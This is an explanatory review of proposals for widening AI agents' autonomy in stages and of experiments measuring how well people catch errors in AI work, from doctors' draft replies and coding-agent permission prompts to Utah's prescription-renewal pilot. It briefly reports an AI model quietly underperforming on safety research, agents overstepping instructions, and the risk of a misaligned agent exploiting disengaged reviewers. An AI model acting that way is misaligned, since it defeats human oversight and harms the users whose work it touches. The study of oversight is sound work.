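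*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for agents in general, based on the role left to the user. It illustrates each with the same request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. A user acting as an operator plans the research and calls on the agent for help with searches or summaries. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part. A consultant comments on the plan and the findings while the agent does the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

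Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. They identify "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for the approver role and warn that a misaligned agent might exploit a disengaged user to gain more autonomy. They also propose that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting.

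Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply a similar separation to two agents in use at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue that goal without step-by-step supervision, but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential actions. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year and may only advise, because a mistake in choosing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well. Both agents operate one level below their assessed capability. The researchers say this demonstrates the framework's effectiveness, but they report no error or incident rates, so they have shown only that a company can apply it.

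### Earning promotion in the Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice*, by Weber and Taneja (2026) of the company Pheo, gives the most explicit rules for moving between levels. In the system it describes, an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It might send routine scheduling messages on its own while a person still reviews every contract it drafts.

An agent starts by observing. It then drafts work in isolation, with a person reviewing all of it. At the next tier its outputs are on their way to real use, and a person approves each before it has any outside effect. At the top tier it acts independently, and a person steps in only for exceptions. After the observation stage, promotion requires all of the following:

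- The share of outputs that people corrected is lower than it was three review periods earlier.
- That share is at or below a set ceiling.
- Enough outputs pass an automatic quality score, if a validated one exists.
- A person explicitly authorizes the promotion.

The system demotes a skill without a human decision if the correction rate rises too far or the work looks too unlike what the agent has handled before. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because unnecessary supervision usually does less harm than undetected errors.

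The weak point is the correction rate, which depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. Suppose an agent gets 10 of every 50 outputs wrong and never improves, while its reviewer gradually loses interest:

| Review period | Wrong outputs | Corrected | Correction rate | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 16% | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 10% | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 4% | 8 |

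With a ceiling of 5%, the agent now meets both conditions on corrections, although only the reviewer has changed. Weber and Taneja recognize this danger and recommend planting errors periodically to check that reviewers are still engaged. But their promotion formula has no condition on the reviewer's catch rate, so a company could follow it exactly and still promote this agent. A good quality score might prevent the promotion, if the company has one.

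Read literally, the rule also blocks any agent that has never needed corrections, because its correction rate can't fall. That is easy to fix, but promotion to the top tier creates a harder problem. People no longer review every output at that tier, so they will make fewer corrections even if the agent gets worse. Automatic demotion then relies mostly on the software's own measures of quality and unfamiliarity.

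The company's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one AI model writing answers and another scoring them. After the researchers turned an expert's material into structured guidance, the average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957. It dropped to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The pilot did not test promotion or demotion, the paper gives no confidence intervals, and no person had validated the answers before the AI judge scored them.

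| Proposal | What decides the level | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gin, O’Sullivan and colleagues | The tool's ability, integrity and benevolence for a task | Proposal only |
| Patil and colleagues | The harm an unreviewed error would do | Proposal only |
| Feng and colleagues | The developer's choice, within a certified maximum | Proposal only |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability, then risk and accountability | In use for two agents, without outcome figures |
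| Weber and Taneja | Corrections, quality scores and human authorization | Small pilot of output quality; rules for changing tiers untested |

Health care has similar proposals. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three stages, in which a system first raises alerts, then makes recommendations, and finally takes limited actions. Utah has begun to loosen doctors' review of an AI's prescriptions in stages, but none of these papers reports a trial of whether widening an agent's autonomy based on evidence leads to fewer errors than keeping it fixed.

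### The argument from trainee to agent

The case for treating agents like residents can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. A worker who has done a task well will probably do it well again.
2. The worker who carries on is the same one who earned the record.
3. The worker recognizes cases beyond its ability and asks for help.
4. The worker suffers consequences for careless or dishonest work.

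If all four hold, a supervisor can reasonably check less as the record grows. None is fully true of residents either, so the useful comparison is how badly each fails for agents and whether something else can replace it.

### Whether a good record predicts good work

Agents have a large advantage here, because a company can test them far more than a hospital can test a resident. If a worker completes n representative tasks without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. Thirty clean tasks only rule out error rates above about 10%, while 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%. A resident may never do a procedure 3,000 times in training, but many copies of an agent could work through that many test cases in parallel.

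Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how much help an agent needs as well as whether it succeeds. In their assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts the tasks alone, and a person or another AI then gives progressively more help until the agent reaches a set standard. This method resembles a retrospective entrustment scale, except that the tester controls the amount of help, so it doesn't depend on how attentive a supervisor was.

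Large-scale testing works only if someone knows the right answers and the test cases resemble the real work. ExxonMobil's data agent meets the first condition, since its output can be compared with the true state of the data. The company's advisory agent doesn't, because engineers have no independent way to check many of its interpretations. The Digital Apprentice pilot illustrates the second condition: when the topics changed, the average score barely moved, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was only 0.77.

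Generalizing from one task to another is riskier still. In Taiwan, residents' individual strengths and weaknesses on particular activities accounted for only 2% of the variation in ratings. Either a resident who is good at one activity tends to be good at the others, or attendings rate everything from a general impression. An agent's skills may be much less even. OpenAI's model that quietly did worse work on some safety research suggests that a good record on one coding task may not carry over to another that needs the same skills. Granting autonomy skill by skill, as Weber and Taneja propose, therefore seems more important for agents than for residents.

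### Whether the worker stays the same

Residents change slowly and mostly for the better, but skills fade without practice, which is why the Utrecht student's permission expires after a year. An agent can change overnight when its developer replaces the underlying model, and Patil and colleagues caution that it may get worse without warning. A new tool can matter as much as a new model, because an agent that could only read a customer database is doing a different job once it can also edit the data.

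An agent could be entrusted again after each change. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a change to the agent's specifications or its setting can invalidate its certificate, and the developer then has to renew it, with a faster process for minor updates. Repeating a set of automatic tests takes much less work than retraining a doctor. But it is hard to decide which updates are minor, since a small change in instructions could alter behavior that nobody thought to retest.

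A company can also keep an agent on a fixed version, which no hospital can do with a resident. In that respect an agent might satisfy this premise better than a person, because it won't get tired or forget a skill after a year of little use. But freezing the agent means giving up improvements, and the customers, websites and regulations it deals with will still change.

Agents that learn on the job create a conflict within the framework. Patil and colleagues argue that an AI doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction, but the Digital Apprentice stores corrections and uses them within hours to guide later outputs. That makes it more like a trainee, but it also means that an agent a manager promoted on Friday may behave differently on Monday, without any update that would trigger a new test. A cautious company would rerun its tests on a schedule as well as after each release.

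### Many copies with the same error

When a program entrusts a resident, the decision covers one person who can treat a limited number of patients, whereas a decision about an agent may apply to thousands of copies at once. Suppose each of 100 residents has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding a new dosing rule. On average one of them will get it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is negligible. If 100 copies of an agent share a single 1% chance of misunderstanding the rule, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 get it wrong.

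Real copies would fall between these extremes, because they see different cases and their outputs vary. Still, a company can't tell from an average error rate in testing how much damage the copies could do on their worst day. It could limit that damage by giving a new permission to only a few copies at first, or by capping how much all the copies together may spend or delete before someone checks their work.

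Shared errors are at least easier to find and correct. If every copy of an agent makes the same mistake, a reviewer who finds it in one copy has found it in all of them, and the developer can fix it once. A hospital that finds one resident's misunderstanding learns little about its other residents.

At ten Cate's highest level, the worker supervises others. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, so one agent could approve another's work. If both run on the same model, the reviewer may have the same blind spot as the worker, and it would be least likely to catch errors that all copies of the model make.

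### Whether the worker knows its limits

Level 3, like the ACGME's indirect supervision, fails if the trainee doesn't recognize trouble and call for help. For this reason, *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) treats humility, including recognizing one's limits and asking for help, as a defining feature of a trustworthy trainee.

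Trainees' views of their own readiness bear some relation to their supervisors' views. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, trainees and supervisors gave the same rating on a nine-point scale 32% of the time and were within one point 66% of the time, with trainees slightly harder on themselves on average. Harrison and colleagues found substantial agreement between practitioners and physicians (a kappa of 0.62). This is modest evidence that people can judge their own ability, since two people can agree and both be wrong, and someone with a fair view of their general ability may still fail to recognize an unusual case.

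Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval, since it may be hard to determine which actions are consequential. The usual response is to rely less on the agent's judgment and set external limits. ExxonMobil's data agent needs approval for consequential repairs, and software also stops it from repeating the same steps indefinitely. The Digital Apprentice would lose autonomy when its work becomes too unfamiliar, whether or not it asks for help.

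External limits guard against foreseen dangers more reliably than a worker's self-assessment does. A rule requiring approval for every deletion works even when the agent is confident and wrong. But it won't stop an agent that misreads a contract and writes a harmless-looking email accepting terms the company never agreed to. A good resident might pause over a comparable case without a rule, because something seemed odd.

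### Who bears the consequences

An agent, unlike a resident, has no career or license to lose. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues distinguish trusting someone from betting on them. A bettor can assess ability and integrity, but trust also requires believing that the other person means well. By that definition, a supervisor who lets an agent work alone may only be betting on it. This needn't be a reason to refuse, since people reasonably bet on machines every day, but supervisors should base the bet on measured odds and a loss they can tolerate, not on a feeling that the agent is conscientious.

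A license also gives patients a reason to trust a doctor whose work they have never seen. Autonomy certificates could give users some reason to trust an agent in the same way. But the certificate that Feng and colleagues propose would establish that an agent operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. It could confirm that the agent consults its user when it should, but not that it does good work.

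Because agents don't face consequences themselves, the main response is to place those consequences on people and firms. Zheng and colleagues hold the organization that delegates authority accountable, and argue that an agent should never have more autonomy than the organization is prepared to answer for. This accountability can provide compensation to someone who is harmed, and it gives the firm a reason to test the agent and restrict its permissions. It can't make the agent more careful during a task, as fear of discipline might make a resident, so any gain in safety has to come from what the firm does beforehand.

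If liability falls mainly on the employee who clicked "approve", the firm can assign her more agents than she can check and still have someone to blame. Yet the firm has the most ways to prevent the next error. It can retrain the model or lower its autonomy level, which she can't do, and it decides how much time she has to review each output.

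## Experiments in which people review AI work

All these schemes for widening an agent's autonomy depend, at least at first, on a person checking its work. Researchers have tested how well people do this by planting errors in the work, and the share of errors that reviewers caught has so far ranged from about one in seven to three in five.

### Doctors checking drafted replies to patients

Many health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now use AI to draft the replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) on such drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each handled 18 simulated patient messages. Every message came with an AI draft to review and edit, and four of the drafts contained errors.

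Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one of the 20 corrected all four, and only five noticed the problem with the child. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited.

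At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. Editing a draft is therefore weak evidence that the physician checked it for errors, as it was with AI-drafted visit notes. Afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. That is plausible, but all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies. The sample was also small, and mistakes in the simulation couldn't harm patients.

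In real clinics, doctors seem much less willing to send AI drafts. In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe three pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on 919 replies by 100 clinicians in the Netherlands. The clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 25% of all replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used.

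A doctor who ignores four drafts in five can't pass on the errors in those four. But the pilots measured how often clinicians used and edited drafts, not how many errors they caught in the drafts they used. This protection also weakens as clinicians use more drafts, and in one pilot the share they used later doubled to 36%. Suppose 7% of drafts are dangerous, the share that oncologists found in a simulated study covered by Hu and colleagues. If clinicians are as likely to choose a dangerous draft as a safe one, and catch a third of the dangerous ones they choose, about 9 replies in 1,000 will be dangerous when they use 20% of drafts, and about 37 when they use 80%.

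Checking AI drafts also takes time. In one pilot, access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading, didn't change the time they spent replying, and made their replies longer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that, in an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, AI drafts often differed from what clinicians would write. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseated, the AI suggested telling her that the medication might take some adjustment in diet. Her physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

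Nothing in that draft was obviously false, so the physician had to think about the case independently to see what was missing, as with omissions from AI-drafted visit notes. The Dartmouth team also adapted AI models to individual physicians' ways of communicating, which cut editing by 26%. That reduction is a gain only if the drafts are better, because physicians who have stopped checking also edit less.

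### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of a more extreme case, with only one planted error in an entire session. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being studied. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission requests displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of a routine one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the request ran nothing harmful.

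Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the automated check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers refused six of the 116 commands the check allowed, but would have refused about 16 (116 × 0.136) if their catches had been independent of the check's. The commands the software missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too. A company that multiplies the two miss rates to estimate the risk of using both would therefore underestimate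 it.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Five out of six testers approved the command even when they were fresh, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but part of the decline may also reflect who reached the later prompts. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment of the swap at random.

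The comparison warrants caution because Anthropic sells the coding agent and published the result to justify making the automated check the default. The company reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped, but not how many safe ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary commands but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic warned at the time that the check could not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

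The testers also had no stake in the code. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read prompts more carefully, so the catch rate in real work could be well above the testers' 13.6%. But people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to be careful, and these testers still approved most of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also offers evidence from real sessions, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so they may have used manual approval for riskier tasks. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were never flagged. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages will differ even when the real risk is the same.

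### How programmers treat permission prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of these approvals are probably correct, because most commands are safe. We also can't learn much about danger from the 3% that users reject. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. Then only about 1 in 220 rejected commands would be dangerous. Users would reject nearly all the others for different reasons, such as a command being unnecessary or not what they wanted.

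Combining the two figures gives a rough measure of the testers' judgment. If they refused safe commands at the same 3% rate as ordinary users, their sensitivity would be z(0.136) − z(0.03), or about 0.8. A reviewer who guessed at random would score zero, and the education experts who checked an AI's judgments of teaching videos scored 1.1.

By June 2026, about half of the people who ran the agent from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands without a permission prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

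Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

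In the same survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. That would be a sensible way to decide what to check, but a person who skims may not notice that a request is for a deletion. Most of Anthropic's testers did not apply this rule to a clearly dangerous command, although they could have.

Programmers who carefully review an AI agent's code may still be careless about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. An action, such as reading a file of passwords, can do harm that never appears in the code.

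Knowing that agents can cause security or privacy problems didn't seem to make developers more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of such a problem often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. These findings are self-reported, so they are better evidence of how developers see their habits than of what they miss.

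Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to check the agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Because the paper covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often such prompts lead to harm. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people would presumably catch even fewer commands that were hard to interpret.

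### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, thirteen times the rate for single commands. A rejection may express a preference, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that people review plans better. A user can turn down a sound plan because she wants a simpler design, or because reading it made her realize she had asked for the wrong thing. Changing course is also easy at that point, because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

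The reasons developers give for interrupting an agent fit this explanation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had interrupted an agent because it misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and only 34% because of a risky or destructive command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let users indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, which would make rejections easier to interpret.

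The high rejection rate also doesn't show that people catch flawed plans. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would stop about 39% of the flawed ones, nearly three times the testers' catch rate for dangerous commands. A company could measure the real catch rate by planting flaws in some plans.

Still, there is good reason to expect users to be useful reviewers of plans, because they know what they want and so have independent evidence about whether a plan fits. They often have no such advantage when judging whether a particular shell command is safe. Reviewing plans may therefore catch misunderstood goals even if it does little to catch technical dangers.

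### Asking less often

If people ignore prompts because there are too many, an obvious remedy is to show fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, including reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

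One group approved or denied every action. For another group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user. The last group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
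|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model filters first | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| User sets rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Neither remedy made people better at judging which actions to refuse. With the filter, seven of the 10 prompts were for unrequested actions, compared with seven of 18 without it, yet people were no more likely to refuse them. People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

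The last figure partly reflects selection, because participants who strongly objected to an assistant reading their messages could choose "never", so the prompts went to people who minded less. Yan also assigned some later recruits to the rules group rather than randomizing them.

Some approvals in all three groups may have been deliberate choices rather than mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Excluding that call, the group approved 66 of 204 actions (32%). An experiment with clear errors, such as a wrong drug or a deleted database, avoids this ambiguity.

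### Reviewing a whole medical consultation

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) gave reviewers much more to look at. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and described their symptoms in a text chat. Each scenario ran three times: with an AI called g-AMIE, with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and with a physician early in independent practice. None of them was supposed to give the patient a diagnosis or treatment advice. Instead, each wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

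An experienced primary care physician then reviewed the case without knowing who had done the interview. She could read the full transcript, edit the note and message, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Independent physicians later rated the results before and after her edits.

| | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
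| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Reviewer saw no clinically important reason to edit the message | 55% | 45% | 58% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 17% | 20% |

Reviewers accepted the AI's messages at the same rate as those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although the AI's leading diagnosis was right much more often. These figures imply that in at least 30% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases, reviewers accepted a message whose leading diagnosis was wrong. Some of those messages may still have been safe, because they listed the right diagnosis as an alternative or recommended the right tests.

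Across all groups, the reviewers saw a clinically important reason to edit about 40% of the sections. Yet their edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. With so few changes, the difference is barely larger than chance could explain, but there is no sign that editing helped overall. The independent physicians found no significant improvement in the management plans either.

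If a worker is right more often than the reviewer, an active reviewer can do harm by changing things that were already right. This failure is different from approving everything, and the reviewer's catch rate would not reveal it. The finding is not conclusive. Vedadi and colleagues point out that reviewers sometimes edited for billing or for other readers, and the independent physicians may have judged those changes by another standard.

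The reviewers didn't know which cases came from the AI, so deference to a machine can't explain how readily they accepted its work. This blinding makes the comparison between groups fairer, but it also removes the risk of such deference, which would exist in practice because doctors would know they were reviewing an AI's work.

Reviewing a case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. That is a useful saving, but much smaller than if approval took seconds. Reviewers described the work as demanding. They took slightly longer on the AI's cases than on the others, probably because the AI's notes were longer.

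The human groups worked under unfamiliar restrictions they had not been trained for, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians' performance. Google developed the AI it was testing. The results are better evidence about how physicians review work than about whether AI takes a better history than a nurse practitioner.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the system talked to real patients. A physician watched each of 100 conversations live, ready to interrupt if she saw a potential for harm. None of the physicians stopped a conversation. That is reassuring if they would have recognized a dangerous one, but the researchers planted no errors to test this. The physicians also spoke to each patient afterward and could correct mistakes then, so an uninterrupted conversation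 may still have contained errors.

### Rare errors, evidence and the size of the task

The three main experiments differ in ways that could affect the catch rate:

| | Replies to patients | Coding commands | Medical consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the work was wrong | 4 of 18 drafts | One command per session | AI's leading diagnosis wrong in 11 of 60 cases |
| What the reviewer could check it against | The patient's message | The command and its context | The full transcript, but not the patient |
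| What she approved at once | One short reply | One command | A whole case |
| Result | Caught 33% | Caught 13.6% | Edits improved 7% of AI diagnoses and worsened 22% |

Reviewers caught a smaller share of errors where errors were rarer, and two other experiments fit the pattern. Yan's participants blocked 60% of unrequested actions when these made up 39% of the total. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 39% of hidden defects, which were in a third of their tasks. If the pattern is real, catch rates may be lower in everyday use than in any of these experiments, because a good agent makes serious mistakes less often than researchers plant them.

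But the reviewers, tasks and errors all differed too. Yan's filter made unrequested actions much more common among the prompts, yet people didn't refuse them more often, which is evidence against a simple rule. The decline in Anthropic's experiment is inconclusive because testers who had seen more harmless prompts had also been working longer.

Access to the primary material clearly did not ensure that reviewers caught errors. The message that the physicians had to answer included the child's symptoms, but most of them still approved the wrong reply. In Google's study, reviewers could compare each note with the transcript, and they were consistently able to correct details that the AI had made up. But the AI asked about only 64% of the warning signs listed for each scenario. When it didn't ask about one, the reviewer couldn't find the answer in the transcript and would have to contact the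 patient.

Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they approved every action. A single action is quick to review, but it may be hard to judge out of context, and there may be dozens more to review. A whole consultation provides the context but takes much longer to read. The experiments can't show whether people check better when they review single actions or whole consultations, because Google planted no errors and nobody has presented the same errors in both forms.

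### What made reviewers look harder

Dissanayake and colleagues also varied whether the agent's mistakes were visible. In some tasks, the code failed an automatic test and a comment explained why. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task immediately after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. The numbers are small, though, and the fix rate did not differ overall between hidden defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after.

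Feedback may work better. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone received the feedback. A company that plants errors to measure its reviewers could tell some of them what they missed and compare their later results with those of reviewers who weren't told.

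Skill in the underlying work mattered more than experience with agents. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, while frequent agent users did no better than infrequent ones. Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and about six on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures activity by keystrokes could therefore classify the most careful reviewers as idle.

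In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how people check a web-browsing agent. They designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tried it with 12 participants. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

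In an earlier part of that research, one participant asked the agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed the log, even though the cart was open in the browser beside it and contained only two items.

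## Pilots that widen an AI's autonomy in stages

How well people review an AI's work matters even more when their reviews decide what it may later do without them. This is the case in Utah, where two companies have started pilots in which an AI handles prescriptions for real patients. A physician approves every prescription at first, and the review then loosens in steps.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the program. It can temporarily waive particular state rules so that a company can test an AI product those rules would otherwise block. The office's slides for the state's medical board, *Healthcare AI*, mention a "digital residency" among long-term ways to regulate medical AI.

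### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The patient proves who they are and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI compares the photo with pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses and other medications the patient takes, and then recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It covers 191 common drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

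Press accounts disagree about how the review loosens. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from a law firm, reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and that physicians then sample about 10%. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, counts patients instead:

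| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 renewals per class would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the AI did anything alone. By contrast, 250 patients spread over 191 drugs come to about 1.3 per drug. Some patients renew several drugs, but a rarely used drug could still reach phase two without a physician having reviewed any renewal of it.

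The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists refer a renewal to a physician, but it sets no required level for any of these measures. It also has no rule for returning from a later phase to an earlier one, though the state can end the agreement at any time.

In August 2026, seven months into the program, Doctronic was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI had therefore not yet renewed a prescription without a physician's prior approval.

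### The named prescriber

Under the contract, Utah's licensing division agrees not to discipline a provider whose only role in a prescription renewal is to be its "named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient. Once prior review ends, a prescription could carry the name of a physician who has never looked at the case.

The contract leaves patients free to sue the company. Doctronic's public terms of service, however, disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts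 have not yet decided whether such a company is liable for errors as a prescribing doctor would be.

### Agreement of 91% and 97%

The first five months of results came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, TechTarget reports, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed these disputed cases. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all the recommended renewals.

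The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. For every 100 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 2 |
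| AI escalated, and the physician thought it right to | 19 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure is higher than the 91% because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the other way around. By Doctronic's counting method, two physicians who each approved 91% of renewals at random would score 99.2% (1 − 0.09²).

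The percentages also fit very different error rates. Perhaps 3% of the recommended renewals were wrong and both physicians caught all of them, while the first also questioned 6% that were fine. Or perhaps 27% were wrong and each physician independently caught a third. The first would then have questioned 9% of the renewals (27% × 1/3) and the second would have upheld the objection for 3% (9% × 1/3), as reported. An error rate of 27% is far-fetched, but the published figures alone can't exclude it.

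The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Doctronic needs good results to reach the next phase, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. They did question 9% of the recommendations, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

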